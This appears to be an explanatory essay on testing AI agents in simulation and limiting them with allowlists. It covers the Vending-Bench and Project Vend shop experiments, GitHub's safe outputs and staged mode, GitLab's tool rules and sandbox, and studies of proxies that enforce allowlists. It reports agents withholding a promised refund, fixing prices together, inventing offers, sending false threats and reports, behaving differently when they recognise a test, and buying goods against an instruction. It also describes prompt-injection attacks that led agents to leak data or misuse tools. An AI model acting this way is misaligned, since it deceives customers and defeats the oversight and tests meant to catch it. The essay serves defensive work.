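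According to former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, cited in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, cutting data centres off completely would require research teams to work inside them. He doubts that the added security would justify this for a company that did it alone. An OpenAI security engineer says in the same article that training runs depend on many outside resources, and that thousands of researchers keep creating and changing environments. Each change could reopen a connection, so the company has to keep checking that the environments are isolated.

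The effect of losing realism is harder to estimate, because nobody yet knows how well training on stored and simulated pages works compared with training on the open web. If it works worse, agents will make some of their mistakes on live systems instead. Testing only on dummy systems carries the same risk.

Training on the live web would still be riskier, because models in development may not have completed their safety training and often run without the protections that released products have. When OpenAI repeated the type of evaluation from July with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An agent that first acts on a live site with those protections in place is probably much safer than the same model halfway through training.

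### The condition for going back online

OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI has not explained what those improvements would look like. This condition is even vaguer than Anthropic's for lifting its parallel ban on live evaluations, which at least requires evidence of reliable detection. A precise threshold would be hard to set while both the models and the monitors keep changing, but OpenAI could still name the tests that count and set a maximum delay between an alert and a stopped run, a limit that the events of September showed is needed.

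The policy was still in force on 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that frontier training has no live internet access and places it in a three-stage sequence of research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. As access widens, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Reviewers must judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach, and an internal advisory group and a board committee may examine their decisions.

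OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would join its next round of attacks on its own defences. That exercise covers OpenAI's systems generally, so it might not give outsiders a closer look at the training environment.

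## A shop run first in simulation and then for real

A developer who tests an agent on dummy systems, or trains it on cached web pages, assumes that its behavior there indicates how it will behave on live systems. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has results that bear on this assumption, because it had agents run a simulated vending machine and then had agents run real ones.

### The simulated machine

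In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charged the agent $2 a day. The agent could search the web, keep notes, check its balance and send email. A second agent played a worker who restocked the machine, collected the cash and set prices on request. Each tool call advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

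The search engine was real, so the agent could find real wholesalers and their email addresses, but its emails never left the simulation. When it wrote to a real address, the software looked up the business and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a plausible reply. To buy stock, the agent had to email a list of products, a delivery address and an account number, and the goods arrived a few days later.

The customers were a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chose a normal price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. The software then worked out each day's sales roughly as

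sales = normal sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety of stock,

added some random noise and capped the result at the number of items in the machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. A price of $2.40 is 20% above normal, so sales fall by about 30%, to 7 cans. A customer of this kind can only buy or not buy. It can't complain, haggle or claim to know the owner.

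The score was the agent's final net worth, which included its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages a run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's lowest result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Its net worth grew in three of the five runs. If we count the other two as failures, a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 5% to 85%, so a shop owner, who gets one run, can learn little from the average about what to expect.

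Many failures began with a small mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might come later that day. It asked for a restock and got an error. A person would have waited a few hours, but in Sonnet's shortest run the agent declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

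Nobody received these emails. With a live email tool, an agent making the same mistakes could have threatened a real wholesaler, or sent the police a false report like the one a later Claude model submitted in Philadelphia.

### The second version and its scores

The successor covers a full simulated year and scores models only on their final money balance, averaged over five runs. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Models have become much steadier. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says in Latent Space's interview *Reality* that they now always survive the year.

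Petersson (2026) reported in a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first in mid-2026, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The newer Opus 4.8 did much worse, which he attributes to Anthropic having removed a part of its training meant to develop business skills. In the latest result, from a version in which agents compete with one another, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the ordinary version.

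A high balance is poor evidence of good conduct. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a larger vending simulation, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 promised one simulated customer a $3.50 refund, did not send it, and then wrote out reasons for and against ever sending it. Competing agents fixed prices together, and some agents invented rival offers to bargain with suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behaviour by Opus 4.7 and calls Opus 4.8 a step in the right direction. A developer who promoted a model based on balance alone would have picked Opus 4.7.

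### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 an agent ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase. Andon Labs reused almost all the code from the simulation and replaced the simulated parts, which took about three days, its founders told Latent Space.

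Some parts stayed simulated. Claudius could message real customers and change real prices, but its email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs staff answered as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The first phase was therefore a middle stage, in which Claudius's actions reached customers but no one else outside the experiment. The customers were Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with an AI, unlike the outsiders affected by form submissions and intrusions from test runs.

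| Part of the business | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff in three cities |
| Suppliers | Replies written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs staff | Real suppliers, found through a web browser |
| Prices | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Buying stock | Simulated payment | No payment tool | No payment tool; a person approves purchases |
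| Restocking | A second agent | Andon Labs staff | People at each site |

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies, and some email could go to people outside those companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget and asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licences, but a human reviewer stopped it.

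### Failures under pressure from customers

Some skills carried over to the office. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, kept track of its stock and reordered when it ran low, but it still lost money. Employees talked it into discount codes and free goods, and it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. It agreed to drop the discounts but brought them back within days. When tungsten cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

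The first simulation could not have produced the discount problem, because it used a formula in place of customers who could plead for a lower price. It could not have produced the invented account either, because the simulated customers paid without asking where to send the money. A developer could have prevented the invented account without any test by having the harness, rather than the model, insert the account details.

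One episode did resemble the simulated breakdowns. Over two days, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, claimed it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and tried to email Anthropic's security staff many times when people objected. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

Sonnet 3.5 had the best simulated results, but Sonnet 3.7 ran the real shop, with different tools and customers who were mostly trying to trick it, so this is not a controlled comparison. Two of Sonnet 3.5's five simulated runs failed to make money, so one real shop's loss does not by itself show that the simulation was misleading. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the shop's balance, because some of them could not have occurred in the simulation.

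### Phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on phase two, describes a better business that had largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got a customer database, a browser, a tool for payment links, and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. Its prompt included an instruction to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

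Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. A fixed rule against selling below cost would probably have worked better. The inventory system held the cost of each item, so the harness could have refused any lower price, whatever a customer had said to either agent.

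Anthropic made so many changes at once that it is hard to tell which helped most. Its employees, who were the shop's customers, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement.

Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agents received $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

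The most useful protection was having a person make the final purchase. At another of Andon Labs' machines, people copied an employee's Slack profile and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to place it. Andon Labs planned to keep a person in that role for high-stakes actions until its models and controls could withstand such tricks.

By mid-2026 the agents at Anthropic could buy from Amazon themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour had recently ordered Claudius not to buy a certain item. Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after buying it.

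### A store and a café in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses that sell to the public. Petersson showed the accounts of a Claude-run store in San Francisco, which took in $17,194 from 512 sales between early March and 22 June. Running the models cost $15,744 over the same period, not counting rent, stock or wages.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm and lost about $6,000, not counting fixed costs. It over-ordered, and when a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get a barista to apply it. Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, which was harder to fool and seemed to do better. But the comparison isn't fair, even though both models ran the same café, because Gemini managed it during the publicity around its opening and GPT-5.5 inherited a quieter business.

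The café's discount failure was very similar to the one at Anthropic a year earlier, but involved a different company's model. This makes it less likely that the problem was specific to Sonnet 3.7 or to Anthropic's mischievous staff. The failure was also known by then, so a developer could have written a synthetic test for it before the café opened.

### When a model recognises the test

A deeper objection to relying on simulations is that a model may recognise one and behave differently in it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time" while running its simulated machine, according to Claude World. In a statement quoted by Radio Royal, Andon Labs thought it likely that the model had worked out that it was in a simulation. Claude Fable 5 went further, reasoning that it could skip a refund for a defective item because the customer was part of the simulation.

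Anthropic has tried to measure the connection. Petersson showed a chart from one of its system cards, the technical reports published with new models. The chart scores recent Claude models from 1 to 10 on how openly they write that they may be in a test, and on how badly they behave. According to Petersson, behaviour changes as awareness rises. The awareness scores are about 2 or less, so such remarks were probably uncommon. But a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would count as unaware.

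A model that recognizes a simulation can behave worse or better than it would in a real shop. If Fable 5 would have paid a customer it believed was real, the simulation made it look worse than it is. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is the bigger problem, because its good results make it look safer than it is.

In an invented example, a model recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real. It therefore misbehaves in 1% of tests, and its chance of a clean record over 100 independent tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. If it recognised none of the tests, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. A hundred clean tests are strong evidence against a 5% rate of misbehaviour only if the model could not tell that they were tests. If it recognised all of them, running more would not help.

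Bad behaviour still deserves attention when a model recognises that it is in a simulation, because models can also mistake real settings for simulated ones. In the Irregular exercises, Claude models attacked real companies while reasoning that everything around them was simulated. An agent that withholds refunds from customers it believes are simulated might do the same to a real customer.

Petersson proposes to remedy this by starting the simulation from a real history. Andon Labs copies a working business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done so far, and simulates what happens next. He reports that agents show much less apparent awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. Andon Labs used the method after an AI-run radio station played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request. It replayed the request 25 times for each of four models.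 Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Zero plays in 25 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The copies also become less realistic as the simulation runs longer. Shadow mode avoids simulated customers, but it can't show how a customer would have answered a message that the agent never sent.

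### Errors of competence

Synthetic tests are more reliable for finding errors of competence. An agent that assumes a delivery has arrived because the date has come would make that mistake whether or not it thought the shop was real, so if it fails in a simulation, it will probably fail in an office too. The invented payment account looks like the same sort of error, so a simulation in which customers asked where to pay might well have revealed it.

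A model that recognised a test could do badly on purpose, but if the developer then withheld access, outsiders would at least not be harmed. How well a model performs can also depend on what it believes about its situation. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Cognition, an AI company, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners when it thought it was running out of room for text, even when it had plenty left. This behaviour might show up in a simulated year but would not in a short synthetic task.

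The test also has to include situations that expose the agent's mistakes. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, the model looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because nobody had bought anything outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. Any simulated shop could include that question, and the answer would be just as wrong if the model knew the shop was simulated.

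## GitHub's allowlisted outputs and preview mode

No set of tests will catch all of an agent's mistakes, so a developer who connects the agent to a live system also needs limits that hold when it is wrong. At Andon Labs' vending machines, the most useful limit was that a person placed the orders. GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, uses a similar arrangement with software in place of the person. In its product GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can request an action but has no credentials to carry it out.

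GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents inside GitHub's service for automated jobs. A team describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new bug reports, and a compiler turns the description and a few settings into an ordinary job. GitHub (2026) opened a public preview on 11 June. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the product moved to general release on 28 October, and the Free, Team and Enterprise plans all include it. The technical specification is still a working draft.

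### From request to action

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) divides the work between two processes. The agent runs in the first, with a token that lets it read from GitHub but not write. To change something, the agent calls a tool provided by a small program called the gateway, which checks the form of the request and adds it to a file as one line of structured text. The gateway has no access to GitHub's programming interface.

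When the agent finishes, a second process downloads the file. This process has write permission and runs fixed code that checks the requests and then calls GitHub. Its credentials never enter the agent's environment. Someone who hides an instruction in a bug report might take control of the agent, but would gain only the ability to read and to add lines to a file. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may get this far, and relies on each layer to contain failures in the others.

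The gateway returns "success" as soon as it has recorded a request, so the agent finishes without learning whether the action took place. The agent can use a temporary name for something it has requested, and the second process later replaces that name with the real number. This arrangement suits bug reports but would be awkward for the shop's customer-service agent, which must confirm that a refund went through before telling the customer. The shop could instead have the second process send the confirmation email.

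### The checks in order

The second process may call GitHub only after a request has passed every check that applies to it. The specification fixes the order:

1. The request must have the right structure for its type. A new issue, which is GitHub's term for a bug report or task, needs a title and a body.
2. The number of requests of each type must not exceed the configured maximum.
3. The process cleans the text.
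4. If the developer has listed permitted web domains, the process replaces links to any others with a short notice.
5. If the request concerns another repository (a project's store of code), that repository must be on an allowlist.
6. The process replaces temporary names with real numbers, and rejects the request if it refers to something that does not exist.

Cleaning is needed because text on GitHub can trigger actions. Other software may treat a comment that begins with "/close" as a command, and writing "@" before someone's username notifies that person. An agent with permission only to comment could therefore cause actions that are not on its list. The cleaning process puts a backslash in front of the command and disables mentions of people the developer has not approved. It also removes invisible characters and cuts the text at 524,288 characters. The specification requires that cleaning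 the text a second time not change it.

The lists have different defaults. The process refuses an action type that the developer has not listed, but an empty list of web domains turns the link filter off. The specification contradicts itself on requests to act on other repositories. One passage requires the process to reject these requests when there is no list, and another has it treat an empty list as no restriction. A developer who wants a restriction should write it out. If the developer leaves out the whole section on outputs, the compiler still permits one new issue per run.

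### One configuration and three requests

Suppose the online shop keeps its website's code on GitHub, and someone opens issue 42 to report that the checkout adds the delivery charge twice. The shop has this workflow:

```yaml
---
on: issues
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    max: 1
    title-prefix: "[ai] "
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---
Read the issue and ask for any missing details in a comment.
If it also describes a separate fault, open a new issue for that.
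```

The first setting starts a run when there is activity on an issue. The `safe-outputs` section is the action allowlist, and it has two entries. Each `max` sets a limit of one per run, which is also the default for both types. The prefix marks the titles of issues that the agent requested. Because the comment entry names no target, the comment can go only to the issue that started the run. This is an argument constraint, and the agent could choose a different issue only if the developer added a setting to allow it.

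In the first run, the agent requests a comment asking which browser the customer used. The gateway has a tool for comments, so it accepts the request and writes it to the file. The second process counts one comment against a limit of one, finds nothing to clean, and posts the comment on issue 42. It adds a footer with the name of the workflow and a link to the run.

The agent then decides that the report duplicates an older one and tries to close issue 42. Closing is not on the list, so the gateway has no tool for it and the call fails. Without the list, the second process's credentials would probably have allowed the change, since GitHub's permission to write issues covers both creating and modifying them. GitHub also defines outputs that let an agent report a missing tool, missing data or an unfinished task, which gives it less reason to look for a workaround.

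In another run, the agent finds two faults and requests two new issues. Both requests have the right structure, so the gateway records both. The second process rejects both because the limit is one new issue. It counts each type of request separately, so a comment in the same file would still go through. The error message lists the titles, and an employee can open the issues by hand.

GitHub rejects the whole group because carrying out only part of it could leave things in an inconsistent state. The drawback is that an attacker who gets the agent to request ten junk issues also blocks the one useful issue. But adding a missing issue is easier than cleaning up many false ones.

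### Why a count limit bounds the damage

Suppose a workflow permits k types of action. Let mᵢ be the limit on type i, and let hᵢ be the greatest harm that one action of that type can do. The harm from one run is then at most

m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + mₖhₖ.

This formula does not depend on how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Even if the agent misunderstands every report, or follows a hostile instruction every time, the shop gets at most one bad issue and one bad comment per run. This bound still holds if the model recognises tests, which would weaken the assurance from a clean record on synthetic tasks.

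However, this bound applies only to a single run. Someone who opens 200 issues could trigger 200 runs and get up to 200 comments and 200 new issues, so the developer also has to limit how often the workflow runs. Similarly, a limit of one refund per conversation and $100 per refund caps the loss at $100 per conversation, but a thousand conversations could still cost $100,000. A daily limit on total refunds would cap the combined loss for each day. A count limit also doesn't detect when a request repeats an action from an earlier run.

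A single action can also do a lot of harm. One comment in a public repository can publish a password, and deleting the comment doesn't help if someone has already copied the password. A pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, counts as one action but may by default touch up to 100 files, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. Developers can reduce hᵢ with argument constraints, though experiments are needed to show how much these help in practice. GitHub also hides passwords and keys that it knows about, and runs a separate job that scans proposed changes for threats. According to its specification, pattern-based detection of leaked credentials is only moderately effective because unfamiliar formats can get through, and an agent may still write plausible but inappropriate text within its limits.

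### What a preview can show

GitHub's preview mode, called staged mode, is close to shadow mode. A developer turns it on by adding `staged: true` to the outputs section. The agent then does its usual work on a real issue, but the second process skips every write operation, such as posting a comment or creating an issue, and describes it on a summary page instead.

The preview avoids some of the problems with simulated customers. A real person wrote the bug report, so any confusion in it is real. The model may also have little evidence that it is being tested, because the gateway can return the same "success" whether or not the action will happen.

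GitHub's *Staged Mode* lists what the reviewer sees for each type of output. For a new issue, the preview shows the title, body, labels and assignees, and for a pull request it includes the changed lines of code. A reviewer can spot a rude comment, a wrong label or an unnecessary issue. But to check whether report 42 duplicates an older one, the reviewer has to read the older report, because the preview contains the agent's conclusion without the evidence for it.

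Like shadow mode, a preview can't show how people would have responded. It also can't show how errors build up over several runs, because each run starts from a repository in which the earlier proposed actions never happened. For example, if the agent tends to reply to its own comments, a reviewer won't find out, because preview mode never posts those comments.

GitHub's preview also shows the reviewer only a sample of the agent's work, unlike the frozen requests in Silverlock's design. After turning staged mode off, the developer runs the agent again on a new event, and the agent writes new text that the reviewer has not approved. GitHub advises developers to repeat the preview and adjust the prompt "until the output looks correct", but gives no numerical threshold for promotion. Twenty good previews in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of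 up to about 14%.

A developer can also set one type of output to preview mode and leave the others live. The shop could let the agent post comments but only preview pull requests, then make pull requests live once employees have seen enough good ones.

According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows to which a developer has given direct write permission. For example, a custom job might send a message to the team's chat. GitHub signals to the job that staged mode is on, but the developer has to write the code that checks for this. If the developer forgets, the job sends a real message during the preview.

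### GitLab's rules for read, write and delete tools

GitLab, a rival platform, applies its controls when the agent calls a tool. It began developing them because its agents could delete files or change infrastructure without any policy controls. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts tools into those that read, create or modify, and delete. Administrators choose one of three modes for each tool, and the software applies the rules for the user's role. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking, "Always Ask" waits for the user's approval, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. A project can make its group's rules stricter but not looser. The feature was still in beta in June 2026.

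Asking a person allows finer judgement than a count limit. An employee can approve one deletion and reject the next, whereas GitHub's second process would treat two well-formed requests alike. But people who see many harmless requests may stop reading them, as Silverlock warns. When a user rejects an action, the agent may also try a different approach, so one refusal might not stop it. Approval also requires somebody to be present. GitLab (2026) announced on 19 November that its agents can run in the background on a schedule, as often as every 15 minutes, in a feature that is also in beta. Each scheduled agent has its own account with limited permissions, which apply even when no employee is present.

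The documentation gives two conflicting defaults. According to a table, the software asks before any write or deletion, but according to a later passage, it allows any tool that has no rule. The difference matters a lot to an administrator who has set no rules, so it is safest to set one for every tool that writes or deletes.

### Failing open and failing closed

When one of these controls breaks, it fails open if the agent can carry on without it and fails closed if the agent has to stop. GitLab's tool rules fail closed, so the agent receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error.

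GitLab's sandbox, by contrast, allows little network access by default. It restricts which files an agent can use and limits flows, GitLab's automated agent jobs, to a network allowlist that initially contains little beyond GitLab's own services and the local machine. A project can add a recommended set of well over a hundred domains, mostly sources of software packages, but GitLab warns that an agent could use them to send data out. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* adds that the sandbox does not cover its chat agent or agents that run on a programmer's own computer.

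GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* says that if the sandbox can't start, for instance because its software is missing from the system image a project uses, the flow runs anyway. It then runs without the file restrictions or the network allowlist, and can reach any destination that the underlying machine can reach. The only sign is a warning in the job's log. GitLab allows this so that work can continue, which has some value when the flow only summarises failed software tests, though even an agent that only reads can leak what it has read.

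This default is riskier than it looks, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 1% of runs an agent attempts something the sandbox would block, and that the sandbox fails to start in 1% of runs. If the two are independent, an attempt goes unblocked in one run in 10,000. But a project whose system image lacks the required program will run without protection every time, so its rate is one in 100. On a 15-minute schedule, with 96 runs a day, that is about one unblocked attempt a day, and 96 warnings in logs that perhaps nobody opens. If the sandbox failed closed, none of the project's flows would run, and the team would probably notice on the first day.

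In May 2026, GitLab's page on the sandbox described the warning but no way to make the sandbox compulsory. By late November, it described a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail if the sandbox can't start. A group's owner or an administrator has to switch it on, and individual projects can't switch it off.

The setting checks that a command with the right name exists and works in the job, but a project with a custom image or set-up script controls what that command does. GitLab accepts that it cannot guarantee isolation for such projects, and also recommends restricting outbound traffic with a firewall on the machine that runs the job. Because this firewall is outside the job, it keeps working when the sandbox does not start, and the project's image cannot replace it.

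A developer can find out how a control fails before relying on it. To test the sandbox, the developer can remove the sandbox software from an image and run one synthetic task on it, behind a firewall that blocks every destination except a dummy server. The control fails closed if the job stops with an error, and fails open if the agent contacts the dummy server. Even if it fails open, the test doesn't affect any outside party.

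## Experiments that measure tool and argument allowlists

GitHub enforces its list of permitted actions in a separate process, where the agent cannot change it. A developer could instead write the list into the prompt, which is quicker and needs no extra software. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared the two approaches, using a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, to enforce the list.

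### The same list in a prompt and in a proxy

Uppala collected 507 tool descriptions based on services such as Stripe and Slack, and labelled each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. Each of 200 tasks gave an agent from one domain a request that seemed to need a tool from another. In one task, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and urgently refund $5,000. In other tasks, the forbidden operation was explicit, implied, or placed after a harmless first step. The model was shown 71 to 182 tools at a time.

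The test had three conditions. In the first, the model saw every tool from both domains and no rule about which to use. In the second, it saw the same tools and a prompt that named the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw anything. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No list | List in the prompt | List in the proxy |
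|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Including the allowlist in the prompt helped every model, but by very different amounts, and a developer could hardly have guessed how the models would rank. Llama, a small model that anyone can download, followed the list better than Haiku did. Claims of special authority worked on Haiku in 96% of cases without the list and in 22% with it.

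The proxy added a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. Uppala measured this on one machine, so a real network would add more, but a language model typically needs at least half a second to answer. For 500 tools, the list in the prompt would take up about 25,000 tokens in every request.

The middle column probably overstates how often an ordinary agent would break the rule, because Uppala required the models to call a tool in every task. A follow-up let them decline, and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. When the allowlist in the prompt was the only restriction, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases. Much of its 11.5% violation rate may therefore come from the forced choice. Llama, which had appeared to follow the list most closely, called no tool in only 13% of them.

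A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a prompt warning it against leaking data, then had it summarise a document containing a planted instruction. The model emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. When software enforced a rule against such emails, none of the five attacks succeeded.

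### What a zero covers

The 0% in Uppala's table follows from the proxy's design rather than from how the models behave, so any other result would have meant a bug in the proxy. The model chooses from a list that omits the hidden tools. It might still write the name of a hidden tool that it remembers or finds in a planted message, so the proxy checks the name again when the call arrives. This protection doesn't depend on which model is connected, but the results in the other two columns may be quite different for next year's models.

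The guarantee covers only the threats that Uppala lists. It assumes that the credential stating the agent's role is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. An attacker who steals the signing key or adds a payment tool labeled "analytics" gets past the proxy. The proxy also can't stop an agent from passing a job to a second agent with wider permissions.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the authorisation software used in the contest. The success rate fell from 74.6% of 788 attempts at the most permissive level to none of 879 at the strictest. The zero result calls for caution because the paper describes the strictest level as having "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, which would block every transfer. Another passage says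 that level allows transfers to listed recipients, so the actual policy is unclear. Participants also chose their own levels. The contest shows that the software enforced its policy, but not that a policy loose enough for a working bank would have stopped the attempts.

The permissive level is more informative. The model never issued a transfer request in 202 of the 788 attempts, so about a quarter failed because of the model's own behaviour. Nearly all the others went through.

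### Why a list of tool names is too coarse

Uppala's proxy lets a payments agent call any payments tool with any values. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the problem with a tool called `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Once the tool's name is on the allowlist, the agent can send any amount to anyone. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a message from an attacker supplies a different account number. The agent then calls the expected tool with the expected amount but the wrong recipient.

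ToolFence, the system in their paper, therefore attaches a rule to each argument. Some values must exactly match the user's request or a trusted record. Others must appear in the output of a particular tool that the agent called in the same session, such as the one that read the bill. Arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a note, can have any value. ToolFence also limits how many times the agent may use each permission.

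Li and colleagues measured the effect of the argument rules by removing them and leaving everything else in place. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on a suite that plants instructions in tool results and in the agent's memory. Without any defence, 45.4% of attacks succeeded. Checking only which tool the agent used and for what kind of effect reduced this to 24.0%, and checking arguments as well reduced it to 5.1%. Adding the argument rules barely changed the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, which was about 45% without them and 44% with them.

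They also tested increasingly strict rules on 285 proposed calls that the agent should not have made. A list of allowed tool names accepted 89% of them. Adding a check on the origin of the arguments reduced this to 81%, then adding a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and adding a limit on uses reduced it to under 2%. None of these rules rejected any of the 227 legitimate calls. The sizes of these reductions are weak evidence of which check matters most, because the researchers deliberately added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test. A shop mainly worried about redirected refunds would benefit far more from checking origins than these figures suggest.

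### Two refunds checked by hand

An action allowlist can be written as a function that takes a proposed call and returns 1 for "allow" or 0 for "refuse". Let t be the tool, x the values of its arguments, o the origin of each value, and c the context, meaning facts that the harness knows without asking the model. Then

allow(t, x, o, c) = T(t) × V(t, x, c) × O(t, o, c) × C(t, c).

T is 1 if the tool is on the allowlist, V is 1 if every argument value satisfies its constraints, O is 1 if every value has a permitted origin, and C is 1 if the situation permits the action. If any of these is 0, their product is 0 and the harness refuses the call.

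Suppose the online shop's agent has the tool `issue_refund(order, amount, recipient)`. A customer logs in, selects order 5117 from her order history and writes that her $40 kettle arrived broken. In one version of the conversation, the agent requests a refund to the card she paid with. In the other, it requests the same refund to an account number that appeared in a message.

| Check | Refund to the original card | Refund to the account in the message |
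|---|---|---|
| T: `issue_refund` is on the list | 1 | 1 |
| V: the order is the one the customer selected | 1 | 1 |
| V: the amount is at most $100 and at most what she paid | 1 | 1 |
| O: the amount comes from the order database | 1 | 1 |
| O: the recipient comes from the payment record of that order | 1 | 0 |
| C: the agent has issued no other refund in this conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 1 | 0 |

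The harness pays the first refund and refuses the second. A harness that checked only tool names would apply just the first row and pay both, even with a $100 cap. Uchibeke's example refund policy, which checks the amount, currency and reason code, would also allow both if the agent supplied an acceptable code.

A fixed list of recipients would not solve the problem either. The shop has thousands of customers, so a list of all their cards would let the agent refund any order to any customer's card. The rule about origin needs no such list, because it identifies the right card for each order.

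The harness needs a reliable way to determine where a value came from. If it asked the agent, planted text that fooled the agent about the account number could also fool it about the number's origin. ToolFence keeps its own record of tool outputs and searches it for the value. This works less well if the attacker can edit the source itself, because a false account number in the bill would have the origin that the rule requires.

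### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write these conditions for every tool that can do harm. In ToolFence, a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, so planted text cannot influence the policy at that point. If the agent later needs a permission that the policy lacks, a separate model reviews the proposed call and can add the permission.

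Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, uses a policy that stays fixed while the agent works. A developer writes the policy in Datalog, a language of logical rules, or has a model translate it from English. One rule for an airline blocks a booking that includes bags if the passenger never asked for any. FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so it can allow an email based on a public document but block one that depends on both a secret file and text from a stranger.

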